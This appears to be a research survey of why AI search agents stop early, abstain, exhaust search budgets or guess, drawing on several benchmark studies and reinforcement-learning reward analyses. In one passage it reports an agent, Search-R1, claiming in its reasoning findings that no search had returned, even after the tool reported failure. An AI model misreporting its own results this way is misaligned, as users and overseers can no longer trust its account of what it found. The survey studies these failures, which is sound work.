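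I would therefore limit the argument to benchmarks where every question has an answer and searches carry no penalty. On those, stopping without an answer while budget remains lowers accuracy. We can't tell from the non-answer alone whether the model reasoned badly, because that depends on the instructions in its prompt.

### Looking for early stops

The simplest way to detect an early stop is to read the final message. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, do this with a formal rule for "premature termination":

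premature = not goalMet(final output, end requirements)

The end requirements come from the agent's instructions and can include labels such as "Explanation", "Exact Answer" and "Confidence". A language model judges whether the final output meets them.

This rule doesn't depend on the budget or the chance that another search would succeed. An agent that makes 100 searches and hits its limit would count as stopping too soon if its output is incomplete. An agent that finds the right title but leaves out its confidence might also count. But an agent that quits after three searches and writes "Exact Answer: unknown", with an explanation and a confidence figure, might pass. The rule detects incomplete output, which is useful to know about but isn't the same as stopping too soon.

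The diagnosis is also unreliable. Bi and colleagues tested their full system, which has similar rules for nine other kinds of failure, on 303 runs where they had planted a known fault. The system's suggestions included the right category in 42 to 46% of runs, compared with about 20% for a language model without the rules.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 difficult questions about Korean culture, media and institutions for *K-BROWSECOMP*, and gave each agent ten search calls. Their list of failures, F0 to F8, has no category for giving up. F0 covers incomplete runs, malformed output and runs with no valid final answer, so it combines giving up too early with failing to deliver an answer. The other eight categories describe problems with searching, reading or reasoning, such as choosing the wrong source or losing track of a clue.

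Their search counts are more revealing:

| Model | Average searches when right | Average searches when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| A.X-4.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Most models search more on the questions they get wrong (including those they don't answer), as we would expect if those questions are harder. A.X-4.0, a Korean model, is the exception. It averages fewer than two searches on its 284 failures, leaving an average of at least eight calls unused. It seems to stop too soon, but often not because it has given up. According to Lee and colleagues, it tends to accept a plausible snippet before checking all the clues, so many of these runs presumably end in a wrong answer rather than no answer. We can use a search count to tell that an agent stopped early, but we need its final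 message to know whether it answered.

For a human comparison, the same study had four Korean speakers each try some of 60 questions, with half an hour per question. They had no answer for 44 of the questions, and each time they had used the full half hour, so these are clear cases of budget exhaustion.

In *KARL* (2026), Databricks AI Research trained a search agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs. The team also combined several signs to sort runs by how they ended. To count as "Giving Up Early", a run had to make fewer than eight searches, use less than 40% of the model's context (the text it can take in at once), do no searching at the end, and end early or unclearly. The team labeled a run "Exhaustive Search, No Convergence" if it made at least ten searches without committing to an answer. On borderline runs, human labels agreed with the rules about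 75% of the time.

One of the team's examples shows how a fixed threshold can fail. The task was to find a cricket match that fitted nine statistical clues. At its eighth search, the agent wrote that it had "limited steps remaining (195)". It quit after its thirteenth search, saying the question might be a puzzle and not about a real match. The team presents this as a case of learning to give up, but thirteen searches is too many for the "Giving Up Early" rule. Under the written criteria, the run counts as an exhaustive search, although the agent had used only a small part of its 200 steps.

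A fourteenth search might not have helped, though, because the agent had already retrieved the right scorecard. It needed to add 33, 11, 31, 2 and 0 from that scorecard to get 77, which is within the range that one clue required. Instead, it kept looking for a page that gave the total, and it stopped before doing the addition.

The same training had clear benefits. On another question, which asked for the publisher of a graphic novel, the untrained model had found the right answer, Sasquatch Books, by its fourth query. But it couldn't confirm the last clue, that the author shared a name with a *Star Wars* character, and it was still searching when its 200 steps ran out. The trained agent didn't confirm the clue either, but it answered Sasquatch Books after 57 steps in one attempt and after 7 in another.

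Training seems to have taught the agent that it doesn't need to check everything, which usually helps. On 87 questions where every version of the model found all the necessary documents, accuracy rose from 53% to 71% and the average number of searches fell from 91 to 32. But "Giving Up Early" also became more common. The Databricks researchers suggest that the agent may have learned a false link between short runs and correct answers. This is plausible because easy questions tend to produce both, but the researchers did not test it.

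The most direct test of whether an agent stopped too soon is to make it continue. Roh and Han did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, which almost always stopped on its own before using all eight rounds. When it stopped, their checker had not found support for every necessary fact on 51 to 79% of questions, depending on the dataset.

Researchers took 511 HotpotQA runs in which the model had stopped searching too soon and forced it to continue until it had support for every fact or ran out of rounds. Accuracy rose from 16% to 32%. The gain was 26 percentage points on questions where the model went on to find all the support, but only 3 points on the others. Making the model use all eight rounds every time gave 31% accuracy, so searching further after it had found all the support did not help.

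This is the best evidence here that agents stop when more searching would still help, because it shows what happened when they continued. It has two limits. First, the documents always contained the evidence needed to answer, which is not true of the open web. Second, a separate model wrote the scored answers from whatever the agent had retrieved, so the test measures stopping too soon but doesn't separate agents that would have answered from those that wouldn't. Nobody seems to have repeated this test on a large set of runs that ended in "I don't know", which would be the natural way to test for premature abandonment.

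### Why a larger budget may not help

Raising an agent's search limit helps only the runs that would have reached the old limit. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, includes a mathematical model of why this happens.

In each task, an agent has to combine several records to work out the answer. A second version of each task keeps all the true records but adds one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer outright. With that document present, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82% to 16%, and its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, although it could make up to 100. Every run with the document still found at least one true record, but the share of runs that found a complete set fell from 45% to 16%.

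Now imagine an agent that needs m useful searches to prove the false document wrong. Before each one, it has a probability s of stopping. If every search makes progress, its chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − s)^m

If an agent has five necessary searches to make and a 20% chance of stopping before each, its chance of making all five is 0.8^5, or 33%. The budget must be at least six, to cover those searches and one initial lookup. A budget of 1,000 gives the same 33%, because the agent can't use the remaining searches once it has stopped.

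A larger budget does help if some searches make no progress, but only up to a ceiling. If each search makes progress with probability p, then even with an unlimited budget the chance of finishing is

[(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]^m

With p = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, that is only 13%. Every wasted search gives the agent another opportunity to quit.

This result describes an idealised agent, and the researchers did not estimate s or p for any real model. Most failed runs in *DRNOISE* ended in the planted wrong answer, not in a non-answer. But the arithmetic is the same for an agent that stops searching and says "I don't know".

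Lee and colleagues doubled the budget from 10 searches to 20 on a set of 100 questions. K-EXAONE, which had averaged 9.5 searches on its failures in the main test, improved from 12 correct answers to 16. Gemma-4-31B had averaged 8.1, so more of its runs must have ended before the limit, and it went from 29 to 28. These changes are small enough to be chance, but they are what we would expect if extra searches mainly help agents that use up their budget.

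### Large models quit too

Smaller models are not always more likely to give up early. In Roh and Han's tests, the 3-billion-parameter model usually searched until its budget ran out, while the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model often stopped before then.

Much larger models also stop searching too soon. The Databricks researchers describe a question on which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, stopped after 25 steps and concluded that the information was unavailable. Their own agent found the answer at step 155. That agent, built from GLM 4.5 Air, a model with over 100 billion parameters, later gave up on the cricket question.

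*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in long research projects. The researchers gave 100 scientific research tasks to eight combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the large model qwen3.7-max. Each run ended when the agent submitted its report or exhausted its budget, after 92 steps on average. The same kinds of failure appeared in all eight combinations, and the researchers trace them to agents failing to check results against the evidence and revise those that don't hold up. The failure types cover far more than stopping, but an agent that doesn't check its work has little basis for deciding that it has finished.

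## How often small search agents return nothing, and whether size explains it

A small search agent can leave anywhere from almost none to more than half of its questions unanswered. The rate depends on the agent, its settings and what its searches return. Two 2026 studies sorted non-answers by type, and in both, agents of about the same size got very different results.

### Twelve systems with good documents

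In *DeepStress*, Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search engine with a language model, Gemma-4-31B, so that every agent would get evidence of the same quality. The model wrote one new document of about 100 words in reply to each query. The researchers controlled whether the document was relevant, whether its facts were right and whether its source looked trustworthy.

One of their sample queries is about Debussy's innovations in orchestral colour. The good document describes them in an encyclopaedic tone. The irrelevant one is about a siege of Sparta in 272 BC. The false one describes Debussy as a 17th-century composer, and the untrustworthy one has the right facts but begins, "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game".

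The researchers made each of three properties hold for all, half or none of the documents, while the other two held for all of them. This gives seven scenarios, including one where all three properties hold for every document. They tested twelve systems, counting each GPT model once per effort level. Every system tried 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus in each scenario, for a total of 33,600 runs of up to 100 searches each.

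With good documents, eight of the systems did as follows:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Missing answer tag | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini (low effort) | 71.0% | 15.0% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-5-mini (medium) | 81.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| gpt-5-mini (high) | 63.2% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 32.0% |
| gpt-5-nano (low) | 72.8% | 19.5% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 80.2% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
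| AutoRefine (3B) | 67.4% | 14.4% | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| ASearcher (7B) | 16.5% | 41.5% | 0% | 42.0% | 0% |
| DR-Tulu (8B) | 59.8% | 28.4% | 0% | 10.8% | 1.0% |

Each row covers 400 runs, so the margin of error is up to about five percentage points.

At low effort, gpt-5-mini abstained on 14% of questions and never reached the limit of 100 searches. At high effort it almost never abstained, but it reached the limit on 32% of questions, even though the simulator returned only good documents. High effort cost about 20 times as much as low effort, counting tokens and searches, and produced fewer correct answers but also far fewer wrong ones.

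Nothing in the harness encouraged gpt-5-mini to finish. Its one-sentence system prompt described it as a "Deep Research system" that should search online to answer the user. The prompt didn't mention a limit, and the harness sent no request for a final answer when the searches ran out.

Among the open agents, AutoRefine, ASearcher and DR-Tulu never abstained when the documents were good, but they often ended without the closing answer tag that the parser needs. Search-R1 always closed its tags and abstained in one of 400 runs.

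ASearcher's 16.5% accuracy is exactly what it gets with no search tool (33% on HotpotQA and 0% on BrowseComp-Plus), so the good documents don't seem to have helped it. Rousseau and colleagues connected the published model to their own harness, and a mismatch between the two might explain both the low score and the missing tags.

### When every document is irrelevant

With irrelevant documents, the same systems did much worse:

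| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Missing answer tag | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini (low effort) | 31.2% | 24.8% | 44.0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-5-mini (medium) | 31.2% | 23.2% | 23.5% | 0% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-mini (high) | 24.0% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 70.0% |
| gpt-5-nano (low) | 27.3% | 37.2% | 35.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 14.5% | 79.2% | 0% | 0% | 6.2% |
| AutoRefine (3B) | 7.1% | 31.1% | 0% | 61.9% | 0% |
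| ASearcher (7B) | 7.0% | 42.8% | 0.5% | 49.8% | 0% |
| DR-Tulu (8B) | 11.6% | 33.8% | 3.5% | 36.1% | 14.9% |

Averaged over all twelve systems, non-answers rose from 15% of runs to 46%. The remaining correct answers came from memory, so nearly all of them were on HotpotQA, where average accuracy was 35%, compared with 0.4% on BrowseComp-Plus.

An agent can return nothing because it gives up early or because it keeps searching until it runs out of searches, and gpt-5-mini did both. At low effort it abstained on 44% of questions. At high effort it abstained on fewer than 1% but ran out of searches on 70%. The two problems need different fixes, because a prompt that encourages persistence might reduce abstentions but would presumably make the agent run out of searches more often.

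In this scenario, the low-effort agent made the better choice by abstaining, since no further search could have helped. With good documents, its abstentions look premature, because the next query would have returned something useful.

Search-R1 kept answering and rarely returned nothing, but its wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. SpiqaDR, a 3-billion-parameter agent that Rousseau and colleagues trained themselves, abstained on 38% of questions and answered 52% wrongly. It did seem to detect irrelevant documents. Its reasoning mentioned them in nearly 80% of sampled steps on BrowseComp-Plus and in almost all sampled steps on HotpotQA, while Search-R1 and AutoRefine almost never mentioned document quality.

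Disreputable sources also kept gpt-5-mini searching. At high effort, it went over budget on 63% of questions when the documents were accurate but came from junk websites. False documents more often led to wrong answers. DR-Tulu answered 59% of questions wrongly when the documents were false and 34% when they were irrelevant.

These results come from 2025 models and synthetic documents, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer agents on the real web. The agents also got one short document at a time, which may have pushed them towards their limit, whereas a real search engine returns several results at once. When human annotators checked a sample of the documents, they said the facts were wrong in 13 of their 69 judgements on supposedly accurate ones.

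The split between abstentions and wrong answers is also uncertain. With irrelevant documents, the figures for individual systems average 17% abstention, but the researchers' breakdown by dataset implies 24%, with correspondingly fewer wrong answers. Both sets of figures give the same rates for missing tags and exhausted budgets.

### A model that had the evidence and returned nothing

Pagadala and colleagues used real BrowseComp-Plus documents. Each search listed five pages with short previews, and the agent could open any of them. The agent had up to 20 rounds in total.

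They ran each question in eight ways. The agent got one of four kinds of treatment: no help, the right page at the top of its first results, an unhelpful passage at the start, or the decisive passage at the start. The conversation also did or did not contain a wrong answer that the model had given earlier. Nemotron-3-Nano, with 30 billion parameters, tried 26 questions. Qwen3.5, with 35 billion, tried 25. Leaving out a few runs that crashed, the results were:

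| | Nemotron-3-Nano | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 203 | 199 |
| No readable answer | 118 (58%) | 50 (25%) |
| – had used all 20 rounds | 106 | 43 |
| – returned an empty answer | 92 | 0 |
| – put the answer line in bold | 23 | 4 |

The last three rows overlap. Qwen3.5 never returned a blank, but 31 of its unreadable runs ended in text that kept repeating. Nemotron failed to give a readable answer more than twice as often as Qwen3.5, although the two models are close in size and both use only about 3 billion of their parameters per token.

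Nemotron returned nothing most often when it could search, but this doesn't seem to come from a tendency to abstain. In a separate test without search tools, four models received passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer. Nemotron abstained least, in 0.6% of its responses, compared with 41.8% for Qwen3.5 and 57.8% for Gemma-4-31B.

Nemotron returned a blank in 19 of the 51 runs with the decisive passage. It gave a readable answer in 26, and 21 of those were correct. Removing the bold formatting from the other six would add four correct answers. Given the same passages and questions but no search tool, Nemotron answered 93 of 104 correctly.

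Its accuracy was 89% without a search tool and 41% with one. Qwen3.5's accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, at 89% and 88%. Having the passage roughly halved Qwen3.5's searches, to about eight per run.

The 58% figure comes from this setup. The researchers had switched off both models' thinking modes and capped each message at 4,096 tokens, and many of the runs included some kind of help. In a larger set of runs, with thinking switched on for Nemotron and a cap four times as high, Nemotron averaged 8.4 searches per question without a hint, fewer than Qwen3.5's 15.2. So Nemotron doesn't always search to the limit, though we can't tell which change mattered, because the questions and the scorer were different too.

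### Do larger models return nothing less often?

If small size were the main cause of non-answers, the larger models in a family should return fewer of them. OpenAI's two cheap models don't fit this pattern. Judging by price, gpt-5-nano is smaller than gpt-5-mini. This table adds up all the non-answers that Rousseau and colleagues recorded for each:

| Reasoning effort | Good documents: nano | Good documents: mini | Irrelevant documents: nano | Irrelevant documents: mini |
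|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.8% | 14.0% | 35.5% | 44.0% |
| Medium | 3.5% | 7.0% | 53.0% | 45.5% |
| High | 8.8% | 33.0% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

With good documents, gpt-5-mini returned no answer more often than gpt-5-nano at every effort level. With irrelevant documents, this was true at low and high effort but not at medium. The effort setting often mattered more than the choice of model. For instance, with irrelevant documents, raising effort from low to high nearly doubled gpt-5-nano's non-answers.

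There is newer evidence from Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, who ran several models on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions and did not force an answer at the limit. They compared three harnesses. The first has an ordinary search tool. The second lets the agent look through the whole document collection with shell commands, which are typed instructions for finding and reading files. The third, their own system RISE, uses keyword search to put likely documents in a folder, adds a table of contents to each, and lets the agent explore the folder with shell commands. The table gives the number of questions out of 100 that ended with no answer:

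| Harness | gpt-5.4-nano (high effort) | gpt-5.4-mini (medium effort) | mimo-v2.5-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search tool | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Shell commands, whole collection | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| RISE | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the ordinary tool, the nano model answered every question, though not always correctly, while the mini model left 12 unanswered. The full-size GPT-5.4, which the researchers tried only with RISE, left 8 unanswered because it reached the limit of 100 model calls, but it had the highest accuracy, at 82%. The nano and mini models ran at different effort levels, so the results can't be used to separate the effect of size from that of effort.

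Changing the harness increased non-answers by Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5-pro from 1 to 18. All 18 runs hit a 90-minute time limit. The shell commands ran on a MacBook Air, so some of these runs might have produced answers on a faster computer. Making the collection ten times larger also increased the nano model's timeouts with shell commands from 7 to 33.

Another way to test the role of size is to compare agents of the same size. Search-R1 and ASearcher both started as the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but with good documents one returned nothing on 0.2% of questions and the other on 42%. SpiqaDR and AutoRefine both started as the 3-billion-parameter version. SpiqaDR abstained on 8.5% of questions and never left out its answer tag, while AutoRefine never abstained but left out the tag on 18.2%.

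Rousseau and colleagues also ran DR-Tulu with a harness that closed the model's reasoning section as soon as it opened. With good documents, the rate of missing tags fell from 10.8% to 3.0%, but the rate of exhausted budgets rose from 1.0% to 21.1%. The weights were identical, so size can't explain either change.

Larger models can also keep searching when it's useless. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with their deliberately broken search tool. The model recognised bad results as accurately as the smaller models did, but after judging five in a row useless, it answered only 19 of 284 questions. Thinking mode made far more difference than size. When the tool was broken, the model answered 97% of questions from memory with thinking on, up from 11% with it off.

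### Declining to answer from memory

Tests without a search tool can't measure how often agents exhaust their budgets, but they show which models tend to decline. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) asked six models for facts from 2002 to 2024 on three subjects: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models should know these subjects to very different degrees, because people write a lot about share prices and very little about old lottery draws. The paper calls every declined answer a refusal, though most are probably abstentions in the sense used here.

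GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model the researchers tested, got no answers right on any subject. It declined most of the lottery questions, which the researchers think OpenAI may have trained it to do. But it declined only occasionally on basketball and share prices, so it must have answered most of those questions incorrectly. The larger GPT-5.4 models also tended to decline lottery questions.

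Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest of Google's models, declined to answer more often on subjects where its knowledge was weaker. It declined most often on the lottery and least often on share prices. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite never declined, although Flash Lite was right only about 36% of the time. So a small model may decline often or never, depending on who made it.

The form of the question mattered too. When Davidson and colleagues proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, none of the six models ever declined to answer, including GPT-5.4 Nano, which did no better than chance.

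The most capable models can abstain heavily. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, with "I abstain from answering" as one of the options. Each question had two versions. One included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with another wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times at high effort, without searching:

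| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Astra, OpenAI's flagship, abstained on 63.0% of questions that had a correct option, while two earlier OpenAI models almost never did. Removing the correct option raised abstention by about 5 percentage points on average, much less than the differences between models.

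Astra was also the most accurate when it chose an answer. Across both versions, 54% of its choices were correct, compared with 26 to 38% for the others. Its abstentions weren't necessarily mistakes, because each question depends on a particular paper's findings, which a model may not know even when the answer is on the list. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the options marked correct may be wrong. Offering abstention probably also encourages it, and a search agent's prompt doesn't usually offer it.

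### What changes along with size

There is some evidence that small models get stuck more often. *WorldBench* (2026) tests agents on general tasks in several languages. Reaching the step limit was the most common failure for the smallest models, accounting for 43% of failures by EuroLLM-9B. Models with lower scores also took more steps, wrote more malformed actions and finished cleanly less often. These weren't search tasks, but search agents also have to keep to a format over many turns, so weak models could plausibly have the same trouble.

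Comparisons between large and small models usually involve other differences as well:

- **Family.** Google's small models never declined in the closed-book test, while OpenAI's did.
- **Training.** Companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, as OpenAI and Google did with the smaller models that Davidson and colleagues tested. Many small open agents have also had extra training for search, which large general models may not have had.
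- **Reasoning effort.** The same gpt-5-mini abstained or ran out of searches depending on this setting.
- **Harness.** The open agents in *DeepStress* had to put their answers between text tags, so they had more ways to break the format than the GPT models did.

Rousseau and colleagues came closest to isolating size, by running six general-purpose Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in their simulator. They don't list the five outcomes for these models, but we can estimate some of them from the reliability-aware score. When none of the documents is reliable, this score gives full credit for a correct answer, an abstention or an exhausted budget. Subtracting the share of correct answers leaves the share of runs that abstained or ran out of searches. The researchers calculated the score in two ways, so there are two estimates:

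| Model size | Correct, good documents | Correct, bad documents | Abstained or over budget, bad documents (two estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 43% | 18% | 0% or 18% |
| 1.5B | 40% | 15% | 17% or 35% |
| 3B | 60% | 22% | 22% or 24% |
| 7B | 63% | 29% | 13% or 16% |
| 14B | 58% | 28% | 16% or 20% |
| 32B | 68% | 36% | 30% or 31% |

"Bad documents" here is an average over the scenarios where every document was irrelevant, false or from an untrustworthy source.

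The two estimates differ most for the smallest models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's costs were so low that it must have averaged fewer than one search per question. The two versions of the score probably treat runs without a search differently, which would explain the gap.

Accuracy mostly rises with size, but neither estimate of the non-answer rate falls. The 32-billion-parameter model has the highest rate on one estimate and the second highest on the other. The estimates don't count missing answer tags, so the smallest models may have failed to return an answer more often than the table shows. Still, in the one series where little except size changes, the larger models give more correct answers and are no less likely to abstain or run out of searches.

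## What makes agents answer, keep searching or stop

Agents of the same size can behave very differently, so size alone doesn't determine whether an agent answers, searches again or stops. The main candidates for other factors are the agent's training, instructions and budget, and what the search tool returns. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change one of these while keeping the model and the questions the same.

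### A reward that treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer

Developers train most leading search agents with reinforcement learning. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the usual reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. "I don't know" never matches, so it earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

This effect occurs in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that has the model try each question several times and scores each attempt relative to the others. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which one is a lucky guess, four are wrong guesses, and three end in "I don't know". The average reward is 1/8. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the lucky guess scores +2.65 and the other seven attempts score −0.38 each. Training then makes the lucky guess more likely and "I don't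 know" less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Abstaining therefore never earns a positive score, even when the model has no evidence.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, analyse a more general reward. In simplified form, a right answer earns 1, an abstention on an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the agent's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This beats abstaining only if

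p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The usual reward sets λ to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining.

To see whether models learn this lesson, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same recipe as Search-R1. They tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had deleted from the collection, using a prompt that allowed it to abstain. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, it abstained on only 3% to 14% across three runs. Model size can't explain the drop, because the same model was tested before and during training.

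Reinforcement learning can also increase abstention. Yang and colleagues also tried a reward with a small penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0.1) and full credit for abstaining when the evidence was missing. To maximize this reward, a model should abstain on an answerable question only when its best answer has less than a 9% chance of being right, but abstention on answerable questions rose to between 61% and 79% within 50 training steps.

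The researchers blame GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts abstain and the other six are wrong, the abstentions score +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 10, so in such groups a mild penalty encourages as much caution as a severe one. Their method leaves out the division.

The 47% figure may also overstate how careful the untrained model was. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so many of the abstentions that training removed probably had little to do with missing evidence.

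### Stopping at the first apparent answer

The usual reward also gives an agent no reason to check an answer it has already found. Yang and colleagues tested what makes agents stop by adding eight paraphrased copies of a claim to the collection, while leaving the original evidence in place. They used a true and a false version of the claim, worded identically except for the answer.

Search-R1 had averaged 2.49 searches per question. That average fell to 1.89 with eight copies of the true claim and to 1.91 with eight copies of the false claim. Search-R1 seems to stop searching when a passage states an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

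Training explains only a small part of this. With the false copies present, Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model did so on 61%, and a 32-billion-parameter version on 63%. These agents stop early but still give an answer, so a count of non-answers would not include these errors.

*WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to make a 14-billion-parameter model search for longer by changing how its training runs ended. The model could submit up to 20 answers to a question. After a poor answer, it received a score and could keep working, though each extra submission reduced its final reward. Its runs became longer, but its accuracy did not improve on every test. It scored 76% on one set of multi-step questions, compared with 57% for a version of Search-R1 that was the same size and also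 searched Wikipedia. On another set, it scored 35% and Search-R1 scored 37%. *WebSeer* also trained the model on examples of self-correction and gave it a different set of tools, so the new reward may not explain all of the difference.

### Small models that answer before they search

Liu, Sun and colleagues found that smaller Qwen3 models searched less, even though models with less knowledge have more reason to search. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B averaged 3.02 searches per question, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1.72.

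One question was where the director of the film *The Great Silence* was born. The large model searched for the director, found Sergio Corbucci, searched for his birthplace and answered Italy. The small model wrote that it needed to search for the director but never did. It named Sergio Leone from memory, switched to Corbucci, and concluded that the name sounded Spanish.

The researchers first tried a standard remedy, training the small model on the large model's successful runs. This raised the number of searches only to 1.89. The large model sometimes used facts from memory, so the small model learned to rely on memory too, even though it knew much less. The researchers then kept only the runs in which the large model looked everything up, and discarded those with phrases like "I remember". They call this the Always-Search Policy.

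| Model | Searches per question | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no extra training | 1.72 | 42.3 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary successful runs | 1.89 | 47.9 | 53.2 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, runs that always search | 2.47 | 57.6 | 70.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.02 | 60.3 | 73.1 | 21.0 |

The search counts are for HotpotQA, and the scores, out of 100, measure word overlap with the reference answer. Bamboogle is a small set of multi-step questions.

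The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, where the main difference is whether the training runs always searched. The gain is 9.7 points on HotpotQA and 17.4 on Bamboogle, but always searching made no difference on BrowseComp-Plus. Liu, Sun and colleagues report gains over ordinary training of 15.3 on HotpotQA and 17.3 on Bamboogle, but the table shows that 15.3 is the gain over the model with no extra training.

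The small model could usually answer correctly when it had good evidence. The researchers gave it the evidence that the large model had retrieved for 926 questions the large model had answered correctly, and it got 74.7% right. But Qwen3-32B also summarised the search results in these experiments, so the small model didn't have to read the original documents.

The small models' estimated confidence was also an unreliable guide to when they could skip a search. The researchers estimated each model's confidence from its activations and made it answer from memory the 5% of queries on which its confidence was highest. This lowered HotpotQA scores by 4.8 and 9.0 points for two small models trained to always search, but by only 0.3 points for the large model.

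The main fault here is answering without searching, which produces wrong answers rather than missing ones. The researchers examined 66 questions that the large model got right and the ordinarily trained small model got wrong, and found false claims from memory or distrust of the retrieved evidence in 33 of them. Teaching an agent to always search might not help if it already searches and then returns nothing, and could even make it run out of searches more often. Other small models, like the smaller one in the HALT experiments, search for too long instead.

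Training small models to always search helped when a search failed. When 10% of the search results were replaced with failures, the two models trained this way lost 2.3 and 1.7 points, while the other small models lost 12.1. After receiving a summary that nothing useful had been found, the trained models tried another query, while the untrained one made up an answer.

### When the search tool reports that it found nothing

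An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even when none of them is useful. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when the tool reports failure instead. They used 300 questions from HotpotQA and 257 from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. For each question, they removed the relevant articles and any other passage containing the answer from a Wikipedia index. Agents could search up to eight times.

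In the first condition, the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. In the second, it returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The third condition added a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown". In the fourth, the tool returned passages as usual, but the system prompt told the agent to answer "unknown" if the results didn't support an answer. Each cell gives the abstention rate on Natural Questions, then on HotpotQA:

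| Agent | Irrelevant passages | "No reliable results" | Same message plus suggestion | Instruction in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15%, 12% | 91%, 97% | 95%, 99% | 20%, 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16%, 41% | 34%, 80% | 70%, 92% | 25%, 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1%, 2% | 2%, 4% | 6%, 5% | 11%, 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0%, 2% | 3%, 5% | 5%, 7% | 21%, 20% |
| Search-R1 | 0%, 0% | 1%, 1% | 5%, 4% | Not tested |

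Qwen3-8B almost always abstained after the message, so it was able to abstain, but irrelevant passages alone had not led it to do so. A vague warning that the results might be irrelevant, followed by the same passages, had little effect on Qwen3-8B or Haiku.

Search-R1 almost never abstained. The message raised its average number of searches per question on Natural Questions from 2.9 to 4.6, but it still answered. In 72% of the wrong answers that followed, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. In one run, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius" after the tool had reported failure four times in a row.

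This is what we would expect from an agent whose training never rewarded "unknown". But Search-R1 also started from a different model than Qwen3-8B and used its own prompt, while the other agents' prompt told them to write "unknown" if they couldn't answer. So we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the reward. The training experiment by Yang and colleagues is better evidence of the reward's effect.

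Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the message for a different reason: they could often answer from memory. After the message, they did so correctly on 39% of the questions on average. The system prompt made them abstain more, which didn't always help. For Opus on Natural Questions, abstentions rose by 21 percentage points, while correct answers fell from 42% to 22% and wrong answers only from 53% to 51%, so most of the new abstentions seem to have replaced correct answers. On HotpotQA, about two correct answers were lost for every wrong answer avoided.

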